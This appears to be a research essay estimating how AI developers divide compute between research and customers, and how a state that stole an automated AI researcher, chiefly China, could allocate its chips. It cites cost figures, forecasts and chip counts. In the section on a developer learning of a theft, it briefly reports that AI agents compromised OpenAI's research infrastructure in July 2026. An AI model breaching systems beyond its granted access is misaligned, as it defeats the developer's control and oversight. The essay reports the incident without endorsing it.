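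A developer that wants to answer customers promptly at the busiest hour needs more chips than it can use at quiet hours, and the spare ones probably count as a cost of serving customers. If research and customers each take $8 billion of compute, and a fifth of the customers' chips are idle on average, research has half the spending but 56% of the compute in use. Its share is higher still if the developer runs experiments during the quiet hours. Idle chips on the research side, such as new racks that haven't yet run a job, lower research's share in the same way.

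There is no public data on how much capacity sits idle. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet full demand. Developers that short of chips probably leave few unused on average, but they could run short at midday and still have spare capacity at night.

### Why inference and customers are different things

Counting all of a developer's inference as customer use understates the share of its compute that goes to research. Automated researchers use inference to read code, plan experiments and interpret results. Reinforcement learning also uses a great deal of inference, because the model has to attempt a task many times before the developer can reward the successful attempts. The error grows as agents do more of the work, and by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was already getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents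 for every human workday.

Counting research inference as customer inference can greatly overstate the allocation gap between a developer and a thief. Suppose a developer gives 40% of its compute to customers, 25% to inference for research agents and attempts at training tasks, and 35% to other research. Its research share is 60%, but someone who counted all its inference as serving customers would put that share at 35%. If the thief's research share were 90%, they would calculate an allocation gap of 2.6 (90% divided by 35%), when the true gap is 1.5 (90% divided by 60%).

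This error may not affect all the reported figures equally. The documents behind OpenAI's 2024 split gave a single amount for inference, which may include use by OpenAI's own staff. Epoch AI calculated Anthropic's inference spending from its gross margin, a method that excludes staff use if the accountants charge it to research and development. The opposite error is also possible, because lawyers and sales staff use models too, and counting their use as research would overstate the research share.

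If a developer trains its next model on conversations with customers, the compute that produced those conversations has served both customers and research. Counting it as research raises the research share. A thief with no customers would have to generate such data with its own research compute or do without it.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

Financial accounts can't settle these questions, because they record whom a company paid but rarely what each chip was doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a form of disclosure that would settle them, as part of a plan to slow AI development in a way that outsiders can check.

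A company would log the chip-hours of every job under one of four types: research and development, external inference, internal inference or monitoring. It would convert the hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents and sort the work by whether it makes models more capable. It would then publish the resulting split, perhaps every two weeks, together with its conversion ratios, and an outside auditor would verify it. The published categories, with Dean and Larsen's example, are:

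| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Inference for users of the company's websites, apps and programming interface | 19% |
| Trained on | Customer inference that the company later uses to improve its models | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Models that check traffic for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities research | Experiments, data generation, training, and the internal inference that supports them | 64% |
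| Other research | Research that does little to make models more capable | 4% |
| Idle | Spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use | 7% |

Dean and Larsen chose these percentages to illustrate what a disclosure might look like. The percentages are not measurements of any company.

The company logs internal inference separately, along with any research jobs that an agent launches, and then assigns it by purpose to capabilities research or other research, so it has no row of its own. This classifies the compute used by automated researchers about as well as bookkeeping can. Counting chip-hours also removes the distortion from prices.

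What counts as capabilities research is a matter of judgement. Dean and Larsen say they have no crisp definition, and they count work that improves both capability and safety as capabilities research. The research share in the example also depends on what is included. It is 64% for capabilities research alone, 66% with the customer inference that feeds training, and 70% with other research. Excluding idle chips from the total raises the last figure to 75%.

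### OpenAI's 2025 share under low and high assumptions

OpenAI has the most evidence to work with, so its research share for 2025 is the best one to recalculate. Both cases below start from the $16.3 billion cloud bill and leave out the chips on which Microsoft serves its own customers. Each row adds one assumption to those above it:

| Assumption | Low case | Share so far | High case | Share so far |
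|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill for inference | $8.7 billion, from the 33% margin | 47% | $7.5 billion, the audited cost of revenue | 54% |
| Research agents' part of that bill | None | 47% | 10% | 59% |
| Price per H100-equivalent an hour | Research pays $1.60, customers $1.30 | 42% | Research pays $1.30, customers $1.60 | 64% |
| Idle chips, 7% of the total | All on the research side | 37% | All on the customer side | 68% |
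| Customer inference that feeds training | None | 37% | 2 parts in 21 | 71% |

The inference bills and the prices come from reported figures. The 10% for research agents is a guess, and the proportions in the last two rows come from Dean and Larsen's invented example. In the low case, the price row lowers the share more than any other row, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the chips it uses for research differ in cost from those that serve its customers.

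OpenAI's research share would be as low as 37% or as high as 71% only if all the errors ran in the same direction. A range of 40% to 65% is more reasonable, and about half is still a fair single estimate. But the full range makes a large difference to the argument about theft. A thief that put 90% of its compute into research could match OpenAI's research compute with 41% of OpenAI's total compute if OpenAI's research share were 37%, but would need 79% if it were 71%.

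## Could a developer move compute from customers to research?

A developer can move the chips it controls from customers to research whenever it likes. The main obstacle is that it would lose customer revenue, which pays for the chips it will use next year.

### What serving customers earns

Forlini calculates that Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. That ratio includes compute used for research, which earned nothing, so Anthropic earned more per dollar on the compute that served customers. If compute is the only cost of revenue, each dollar spent on inference for customers brings in 1 ÷ (1 − gross margin) dollars, or $2.50 at a gross margin of 60%.

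Suppose a developer with that margin spends $10 billion a quarter on compute, split equally between research and customers, and considers moving $1 billion of compute from customers to research for one quarter. The chips cost the same either way, so the developer would give up the $2.5 billion those customers would have paid. If it serves them instead, it can spend that $2.5 billion on more compute the next quarter. Even if only half of the added compute goes to research, research gets $1.25 billion of compute the next quarter instead of $1 billion now, and the other half earns more revenue.

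If all the later compute would go to research, the move makes sense only when research compute today is worth more than 1 ÷ (1 − gross margin) times as much as research compute a few months from now. The threshold is 1.5 at OpenAI's 2025 margin of 33%, 2.5 at a margin of 60% and 5 at 80%. Few developers would ordinarily value speed that highly, but one racing a thief that has the same automated researcher might, because chips that arrive next year could be too late.

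The example somewhat overstates the value of keeping customers. Part of what they pay goes to salaries and commissions, and new chips often take much longer than a quarter to arrive. A developer would also turn away its least profitable users first, which at OpenAI are the people who pay nothing. PitchBook estimates the cost of serving them at $2.9 billion, nearly a fifth of OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill. If OpenAI dropped them, it would mostly lose future subscribers.

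Revenue also backs the loans that pay for new chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's chips. Anthropic will lease the chips for five years, and its payments will repay the debt. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that guaranteed debt carries 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee carries 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also last in line for repayment. Lenders therefore already charge extra for the risk that Anthropic stops paying. If Anthropic abandoned its customers, the next loan would cost more or might not be available.

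Anthropic's contracts require it to pay for its chips whether it uses them to serve customers or to do research. Forlini puts its commitments for future compute and infrastructure at $542 billion to $567 billion, with some deals lasting up to 20 years, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, which would pay for more than three years of compute at the third quarter's rate of spending, even without any revenue. But according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and if that continued, the money would last only about 15 months. Anthropic could afford to lose a few months of sales, but it could not keep growing for long without them.

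Customers also supply information. In a podcast interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said that the company does not train on business customers' data and trains on other users' data only if they agree. But customers report where the models get stuck, and Anthropic makes those failures into targets for training. Moving compute away from customers would reduce these reports, but the loss is probably small for automating AI research, because the developer's own staff use its coding agents heavily and run into many of the same failures.

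### Why neither use should crowd out the other

In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Ege Erdil argues that a developer should use similar amounts of compute for training models and for running them. A developer can get better answers by training the model more, or by using more compute each time the model answers. For example, it can train a small model on far more text than usual, which takes more compute at first but reduces the compute needed for every later answer. Or it can have a weaker model reason at length, or produce many answers and pick the best.

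Erdil draws on a 2023 review of these techniques by Villalobos and Atkinson. As a rule of thumb, they say each technique can cut the compute needed for either training or inference by about a factor of ten, while raising the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Erdil simplifies this to an even trade. A developer that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference could then use 10 on each and give its users answers of the same quality, reducing its total from 101 units to 20.

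The trade need not be even. Suppose that multiplying training compute by 10^β lets the developer divide inference compute by 10^α. When the developer has found the cheapest combination, a small further step along this trade can't save anything, so the added training cost must equal the saving on inference:

β × training = α × inference

Training's share of the total is then α ÷ (α + β). If ten times the training cuts inference by a factor of ten, that share is one half, and if it cuts inference by a factor of a hundred, the share is two thirds. One use would be ten times as large as the other only if the exponents differed tenfold, and Erdil finds no evidence of a trade that uneven.

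OpenAI's even split in 2025 doesn't directly confirm Erdil's argument, because Erdil compares training a model with using it, and final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. That was about $0.5 billion, compared with $1.8 billion for inference. The difference is within the factor of ten that Erdil allows.

One could count all research as training, since experiments also find ways to make models cheaper to run. But the formula then fits 2024 poorly, when research took about 74% of OpenAI's compute. That share would be the cheapest choice only if a tenfold increase in research cut the cost of inference by a factor of about 700. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI was growing fast and did its research for the much larger number of customers it expected to have. Erdil's calculation assumes that a developer knows its future demand, which a fast-growing company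 can't.

If Erdil is right, the victim's research share is unlikely to fall to something like 10%, however many customers the victim gains, because having more customers makes it more worthwhile to train models that need less compute to run. That limits the allocation gap. The gap could still exceed that limit if developers run out of known ways to reduce inference compute, a possibility Erdil raises, and keep gaining customers.

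### How the split has moved in practice

The clearest recorded shift was from research towards customers. In the spring of 2025, people flooded OpenAI's new image generator with requests, and other developers were short of capacity too. Creative Strategies' *We Do Not Have Enough Compute*, written at the time, reports that xAI had to move compute towards inference within about a week because its Grok 3 model had become popular in India. Google was also giving more of its chips to its newest Gemini model. Creative Strategies warned that developers could not meet all this demand without setting back their future models.

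In 2026 Anthropic had the worst shortage. Axios notes that developers often have to buy capacity before they know what demand will be, and Anthropic had bought too little. Alderson's *Is the AI compute crunch here?* cites a status page that showed Anthropic's main website up 98.92% of the time over 30 days, which means nearly eight hours of downtime.

Anthropic responded mainly by getting its customers to use less. It cut quotas at peak hours and offered incentives for off-peak use, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that Anthropic also stopped flat-rate subscribers from running third-party agent software, which can make thousands of requests a day. An expert interviewed for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* says that Anthropic made a smaller model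 the default and that ChatGPT sends easy questions to cheaper models. A developer that wanted to free chips for research could use the same measures.

Anthropic could have ended the rationing sooner by taking compute away from research, but Rao said in the May 2026 interview that the company keeps a minimum amount for model development, even if that makes customers harder to serve. Above that minimum, each team describes what it would do with more compute, and the company weighs the likely returns. These discussions took place in daily meetings, according to *Krishna Rao* (2026), the Invest Like the Best podcast's summary of the episode. Rao also said that the compute Anthropic's employees use internally could bring in billions of dollars of revenue if it were used to serve customers.

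All this shows that Anthropic protects its research compute from customer demand, but not that it moves compute from customers to research. Clear examples of a developer doing that are hard to find. FutureParty attributes the end of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to the need to free up resources, but OpenAI may have used them for other customers. When the interviewer asked Rao what Anthropic would do if its compute suddenly doubled, Rao said it would put the new chips to work very quickly and probably divide them much as it does now. Anthropic evidently thought at the time that the balance between customers and research was about right.

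Developers seem to face no technical barrier to moving compute from customers to research. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and Rao said it uses all three kinds to serve customers, develop models and run internal tools. Software that Anthropic spent years building assigns each job to a suitable chip. Rao said that a year or two earlier, the company would have struggled to put a mixed batch of new chips to use quickly.

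OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how quickly a developer can reassign research compute. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its newest model, to higher-security systems. Over the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The chips assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

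Researchers found other uses for the chips within days. OpenAI says that such compute will naturally flow to other work within research. It doesn't mention moving any to customers, although it had many. Because all of these moves stayed within research, they show that chips can be reassigned in a week, but not whether management would let customers go without compute.

### What automated research would do to the split

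If AI systems can do most of a researcher's work, research compute becomes more valuable and the threshold for moving it away from customers is easier to pass. Dean's forecast for the scenario *AI 2027* assumes that this happens. It gives the following division of a leading company's compute:

| Use | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
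| Data generation | 20% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 5% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| Research automation | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Customers | 30% | 28% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| *Average compute, million H100-equivalents* | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

Two of the columns total 99% because of rounding. Everything except customers and monitoring adds up to 68% in 2025 and 83% at the end of 2027.

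Dean expects the customers' share of compute to fall because the company will delay releasing its best models and use them to speed up its own research. In Dean's forecast, experiments grow the most because once research labour is cheap and plentiful, the company has more ideas than it has compute to test. Dean limits the automated researchers to 6% because running more of them would take chips from the experiments they need.

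Customers' share of the company's compute falls, but the amount they use grows from about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.2 million in the third quarter of 2027. It shrinks only in the last quarter, when the company is racing its rivals, and then by just a tenth. Revenue triples from 2026 to 2027 while customer compute grows by about 60%, so each chip that serves customers would have to bring in nearly twice as much. That may be achievable, since Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

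Dean published the forecast in April 2025, and it has not been very accurate for its early years. It put research at 65% of compute in 2024, slightly below the roughly 70% that OpenAI's accounts suggest. It predicted a small rise to 68% in 2025, but OpenAI's share fell to about half and Anthropic's was about 60%. Its prediction for 2026 is 70%, which is above the rough range for OpenAI and just above the top of Anthropic's. The forecast did not anticipate how much compute customers would take, which was the main development of 2025 and 2026.

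Dean probably also misjudged how OpenAI used its research compute. He put experiments at just 4% of the company's compute in 2024, while Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes from press reports that experiments took most of it. Some of the difference is in labeling, because Epoch AI classes as experiments a good deal of what Dean classes as training runs. Even so, a company that already uses most of its research compute for experiments can't free much more by scaling back its final training runs. If its automated researchers need more experiments, it will have to take chips from customers or buy more.

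Monitoring may also take more compute than Dean assumed. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference it covers, according to The Rundown AI, although the figure varies a lot with the kind of work. Dean's method assumes about 5%. At 20%, monitoring all the customer and agent traffic in the 2026 column would take more than 6% of the company's compute instead of 2%.

### The growth of internal agents

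According to OpenAI's figures, by mid-August 2026 the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day through coding agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The median was $14 in late March, according to Tunguz. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was recently doubling about every month.

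The growth was not smooth. Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing a plateau at around $150 from June into July, then a steep climb to about $600 by late August, and guesses that staff had just gained access to Astra. If so, the jump may reflect a more expensive model as well as more use. A monthly doubling based on one or two such jumps is a poor guide to growth over the next year.

The median and the top tenth together imply an average of at least $940 per person per day, and it could easily be several times that. For a rough estimate of the compute involved, suppose that 2,000 people average $3,000 a day (both numbers are invented) and that OpenAI's own cost is half its list price. The agents would then cost OpenAI about $1.1 billion a year, or 2% of the $50 billion it planned to spend on compute in 2026. That is the same order of magnitude as Dean's 4%.

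In August 2026, research agents probably still used a small share of OpenAI's compute. If their use kept doubling every month from a 2% share while OpenAI's total compute tripled in a year, they would take all of its compute in six to seven months. That can't happen, so the growth must slow. Whether it slows at a 6% share, as in Dean's forecast, or at 30% depends on how much useful work the agents can do before they run out of compute for experiments. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, which suggests that agents were adding to the demand for experiments, although the growth in OpenAI's compute would have raised the number anyway.

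Rao gives the same reason for Anthropic's internal use of compute. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes more than 90% of the company's code, and Anthropic gives up revenue to run it because its current models help build the next ones.

### The pull from customers

Customer demand has been growing fast too. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) processed by AI services has been growing about tenfold. Epoch AI's later figures on chip sales and performance show capacity for agents' long tasks growing 4.6-fold in a year,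 still less than half the growth in demand.

These measures of demand are weak. Epoch AI doesn't know how many of the tokens came from small, cheap models, and better efficiency reduces compute per token and attracts new uses. Revenue growth may also be slowing. You and Bye note that the two companies nearly doubled their combined revenue in the first quarter and then took about four months to double it again.

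A shortage pushes the split in both directions. Developers can raise prices, as Epoch AI expects them to for the largest models, and earn the same revenue with fewer chips, which frees chips for research. But higher prices also raise the gross margin, so a developer gives up more money for each chip it moves to research. At an 80% margin, it would have to value research compute now at five times its value a few months later before it turned a paying customer away.

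Up to late 2026, customers' demand seems to have had the stronger effect. Research shares fell in 2025, and the 2026 figures show no sign of the steep rise in Dean's forecast. The forecast could still prove right about a company with a true automated researcher, which OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028. Such a company would gain much more from research compute than today's companies do. The argument about theft concerns a company of this kind, so the research shares of 2025 and 2026 may well understate the victim's share at the time of the theft.

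### If the developer learned of the theft

Suppose a developer finds out that a state has copied its automated researcher. Take one that resembles OpenAI in 2025, with half of its compute in research, about 18% serving people who pay nothing and 32% serving those who pay. The table shows what it could free by giving up more and more of its service. The last column gives the allocation gap if the thief has 90% of its own compute in research, a figure chosen for illustration:

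| Measure | Customers' share | Research share | Allocation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 50% | 1.8 |
| End free service | 32% | 68% | 1.3 |
| Also halve the compute for paying customers | 16% | 84% | 1.1 |
| Stop serving customers | 0% | 100% | 0.9 |

The developer could remove more than half of the thief's advantage without turning away any paying customers. It could halve the compute it uses for them by moving them to smaller models and setting tighter limits, as Anthropic did on a smaller scale in 2026. Service would get worse and some customers would leave, but the business would survive for a while.

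A developer could probably move chips from customers to research within days or weeks. A server that runs the model for customers can, with little change, run it as an automated researcher or generate training data. Large training runs are harder to move onto these chips because they need many closely connected chips in one place. Dean judged that OpenAI's chips in 2024 were too scattered among suppliers to support a much bigger run than the company had already made. But final training runs use a small part of research compute, and most experiments are much smaller. A developer that acted decisively could probably raise the share of its compute used for research from 50% to between 70% and 85% within a month.

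None of this helps a developer that doesn't know about the theft. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer might learn of the theft only from the thief's later progress. Until then, the developer would keep dividing its compute as its business required, and the thief would keep its full advantage.

Even a developer that did know might have to slow its research before speeding it up. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. Reinforcement learning compute fell sharply while teams adapted, and OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. A developer whose weights had just been stolen would have at least as much reason to lock down its systems, and to find the intruder before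 copying its best model to more machines.

Management would also have to be willing to lose business to rivals that had suffered no theft. Many companies have built products on Claude or GPT models and would look for another supplier if they lost access. A full quarter without revenue would cost Anthropic $16.8 billion at its third-quarter rate, about an eighth of its cash. OpenAI's operating loss that quarter was slightly larger than its revenue, so without customers the loss would have roughly doubled.

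Anthropic's leaders have more freedom to accept such a loss than most companies' leaders do. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. After the share sale, a single share held through the founders' company will carry 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will choose most of the directors. Shareholders who objected could not easily force the company to put its customers first. Lenders and suppliers would have more influence, because Anthropic needs them for its future compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of that compute and also compete with Anthropic, and Forlini reports that Anthropic has warned they could put their own needs first.

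A government could remove some of these limits by paying the developer for lost sales, or by finding chips elsewhere so that no customers had to be disconnected. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute is not used for frontier AI. At the end of 2025, customers used around half of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents. To add that much compute to OpenAI's research while keeping its customers connected, a government would have had to find about 850,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 4% of the world's stock at the time. The chips would come from other companies' customers, and the developer would have to secure each new data centre before it could safely run the model there.

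## How much of its compute could a state thief give to research?

The last section assumed, for illustration, that the thief put 90% of its compute into research. Whether a state could reach that share depends on what its chips are already used for and how well they would run the stolen model. China is the obvious case to test, because Anthropic describes it as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories trying to build frontier AI, and because several groups have tried to count its chips.

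### How much compute China has

About 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch uses customs records and adds the chips that China makes itself. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, so trade data show where most of them go next. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that China has 18% of the chips by number, so the average chip there is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

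These percentages are based on where chips are located, so they exclude capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. They probably include some smuggled chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, notes that from April 2024 to June 2025, Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia at prices typical of AI servers, but Malaysia reported sending only $0.6 billion. Smugglers may hide a shipment from the country it leaves and still declare it on arrival.

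A narrower count covers only what Chinese companies openly bought. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, they own just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100-equivalents. Chinese figures are roughly similar. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a national total of 788 exaflops in June 2025 and a forecast of 1,037 by the end of that year. One exaflop is about what 1,000 H100s can do in 16-bit arithmetic, so the forecast also comes to about 1 million H100-equivalents.

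Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It also implies that China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million more, for a total of about 1.9 million, with a range of 1.5 million to 2.8 million. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) mentions another estimate, of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. The two estimates are compatible because many of the newer chips count as more than one H100-equivalent.

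Rented capacity is the least certain part. Cloud providers don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers (*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*). American rules generally let a Chinese company use advanced chips in a foreign data centre if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, has reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and it rents servers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

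ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including compute it rents, or about an eighth of the world's total. Subtracting the 1.9 million inside the country leaves about 0.8 million rented abroad. A colleague at ChinaTalk who hadn't seen the 2.7 million figure estimated that China's AI workloads need 2.8 million. The colleague concedes that the two estimates could both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

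| Estimate | Bought or made in China | Smuggled | Rented abroad | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's count of chip owners, end of 2025 | Yes | No | No | about 1 million |
| Forecast cited by Tao, end of 2025 | Yes | Probably not | No | about 1 million |
| Epoch AI's smuggling report, end of 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | about 1.9 million |
| Epoch AI's customs data, 2022 to 2026 | Yes | In part | No | about 10% of the world's compute |
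| ChinaTalk | Yes | Yes | Yes | about 2.7 million |

The 1.9 million matters most for a thief, because using rented chips for research with the stolen model would require copying the weights onto machines that a foreign company runs. The operator might discover the weights, and the American government could have the thief's access cut off.

The total has grown in 2026, mostly through Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. Legal imports have added little. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 Nvidia H200 chips have entered mainland China since the American government allowed their sale in December 2025. With some further smuggling and the output of smaller Chinese chipmakers, the stock in China should be around 3 million at the end of 2026. Nvidia alone will ship about 23 million this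 year, so China's share of the world's compute is almost certainly falling.

### Who has the chips

Dean's forecast includes an early estimate of how China divides its compute. Dean estimated that China used about 14% of the world's compute in late 2024. He counted all the compute owned by ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu (9% of the world's total) and half of the compute owned by countries other than the United States and China, since much of that was in Malaysia and Singapore. He expected a fifth of China's compute to go to developing general AI, which would have been about 3% of the world's compute, or roughly 240,000 H100-equivalents.

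The 14% figure is well supported, because ChinaTalk's figure for the same things a year later is similar, at an eighth. Dean's figure of a fifth is less well supported, because he gives no source for it. It also covers more than research, since he counts all of OpenAI's compute as going to general AI, including what serves customers. China's research share would therefore have been less than a fifth.

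Nobody appears to have published a newer, similar estimate, but the fraction must have risen. By the estimate below, serving the customers of Chinese AI companies now takes roughly a sixth of the compute China uses, and research uses additional compute.

Chinese compute is also scattered across many sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate is based on the site's power capacity, which Cottier and Bye inferred from satellite images of its cooling equipment. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. If China now has close to 3 million H100-equivalents, the Huawei site has about 3% of them. The biggest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has about 14 times as much compute as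 the Huawei site.

Some of the chips would be hard for the state to find. Grunewald describes Chinese financing filings in which Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor. According to the filings, the distributor bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. Companies that have hidden their chips from American investigators may not have told their own government about them either.

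A thief with scattered chips could still run most experiments, because they are small, and could run copies of an automated researcher wherever a few dozen well-connected chips are free. Scattering would be a greater handicap later, when the thief wanted to train a large successor to the stolen model.

### Customers

Six Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as their American rivals OpenAI and Anthropic. Stewart puts their annualised revenue at $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Z.ai, $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax.

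Revenue is a poor guide to how much compute these customers use, because most Chinese users pay nothing. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* gives monthly users of about 380 million for ByteDance's Doubao, 170 million for Alibaba's Qwen and 130 million for DeepSeek. MiniMax's apps had about 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, and only 6% of them paid. The apps' gross margin was 4.7%.

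The compute used to serve these customers can be estimated from its cost. According to 张, The Information reports that OpenAI spends $3.9 billion a year on inference for users who don't pay. That is more than PitchBook's estimate, and it works out at about $4.50 per user. At the same rate, the 680 million users of the three Chinese apps would cost about $3.1 billion a year. For paid services, gross margins range from 25% for Z.ai's API to between 70% and 80% for DeepSeek's. If the average is 50%, the six companies spend another $5.5 billion a year to deliver $11 billion of sales. The total of $8.6 billion would pay for 500,000 to 650,000 H100-equivalents running all year, at $1.50 to $2 an hour each.

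That is between an eighth and a fifth of China's compute in late 2026, depending on whether the total includes rented capacity. The estimate probably overstates the compute a Doubao user needs, because it assumes the same amount as for a ChatGPT user. But it leaves out the many smaller companies that run Chinese models for their own customers, and the AI features inside ByteDance's and Alibaba's other products.

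Research shares at the specialist developers look high. 张 reports that DeepSeek puts more than 70% of its compute into training rather than inference, and MiniMax and Z.ai gave 79% and 95% to research in 2025. But the MiniMax and Z.ai figures are already old. Z.ai's annualised revenue is now 33 times what it was in the first half of 2025. At a 25% margin, serving its customers costs about $1.35 billion a year, while in early 2025 it spent $366 million a year on research compute. If the cost of serving customers is mostly compute, Z.ai now uses more than half of its compute for customers unless its research budget has nearly quadrupled.

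Chinese developers can shift some of this burden to other companies because they usually publish their weights. When Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026, 12 other companies were serving the model within a day and 26 within three weeks. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, although total use grew by 17%. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. A developer that publishes its weights loses most of the revenue, but other companies' chips then handle most of the traffic. This frees compute for China as a whole only if those chips are abroad. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* found that Western hardware still served most of DeepSeek's output.

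Customer demand still strains the chips that a developer keeps. Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* describes how Moonshot nearly ran out of server capacity and stopped taking new subscribers until it had added more. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad in September 2026 because it could not meet demand at home. If the state moved chips to research, it would take them from companies that already have too few.

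### Recommendation systems and the state's own uses

The largest Chinese owners of chips are internet companies whose main business is advertising, shopping and games. Dean estimated that Google and Meta used only about 30% of their chips for general AI in 2024, and most of the rest to recommend videos, posts and products. ByteDance and Alibaba run similar businesses, so an order to put research first would take chips from the recommendation systems that produce their income.

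These businesses also pay for the chips. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that Chinese capital spending on AI will reach 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026. The six companies' AI revenue equals only 8% of that. So China, unlike an American developer, could drop most of its AI customers without losing much of the money that funds its data centres. It would lose far more by shutting down the recommendation systems. A state can cover that loss from its treasury for a while, as the argument about theft supposes, but it would have to replace the internet companies' profits, not just chatbot revenue.

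The state would have its own uses for the stolen model. Lohn thinks that China has more reason to steal AI than before, mainly because the best models now give an advantage in cyberattacks, and points out that Anthropic's Mythos was not on sale, so China could learn what it can do only by stealing it. A thief with that motive might put its hackers ahead of its AI researchers, but the hackers would not need many chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which a freely available Chinese model built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Ten thousand attacks at that price would cost $10 million, which would rent fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents for a year. Even if the stolen model cost ten times as much to run, the attacks would take less than 1% of China's stock of chips.

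Other state uses could grow much larger. Anthropic, which campaigns for tighter export controls and so has an interest in the matter, says that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate drone swarms. It expects frontier models to make censorship and surveillance cheaper and far more pervasive. Reading a whole population's messages can expand to use the compute available, although a small model trained on the stolen model's output could do most of it. Anthropic also expects advanced models to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials. If a government had just acquired thousands of artificial scientists, its ministries would ask for them, and their work for a chip factory or a weapons laboratory would not count as AI research.

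### Would the stolen model run well on Chinese chips?

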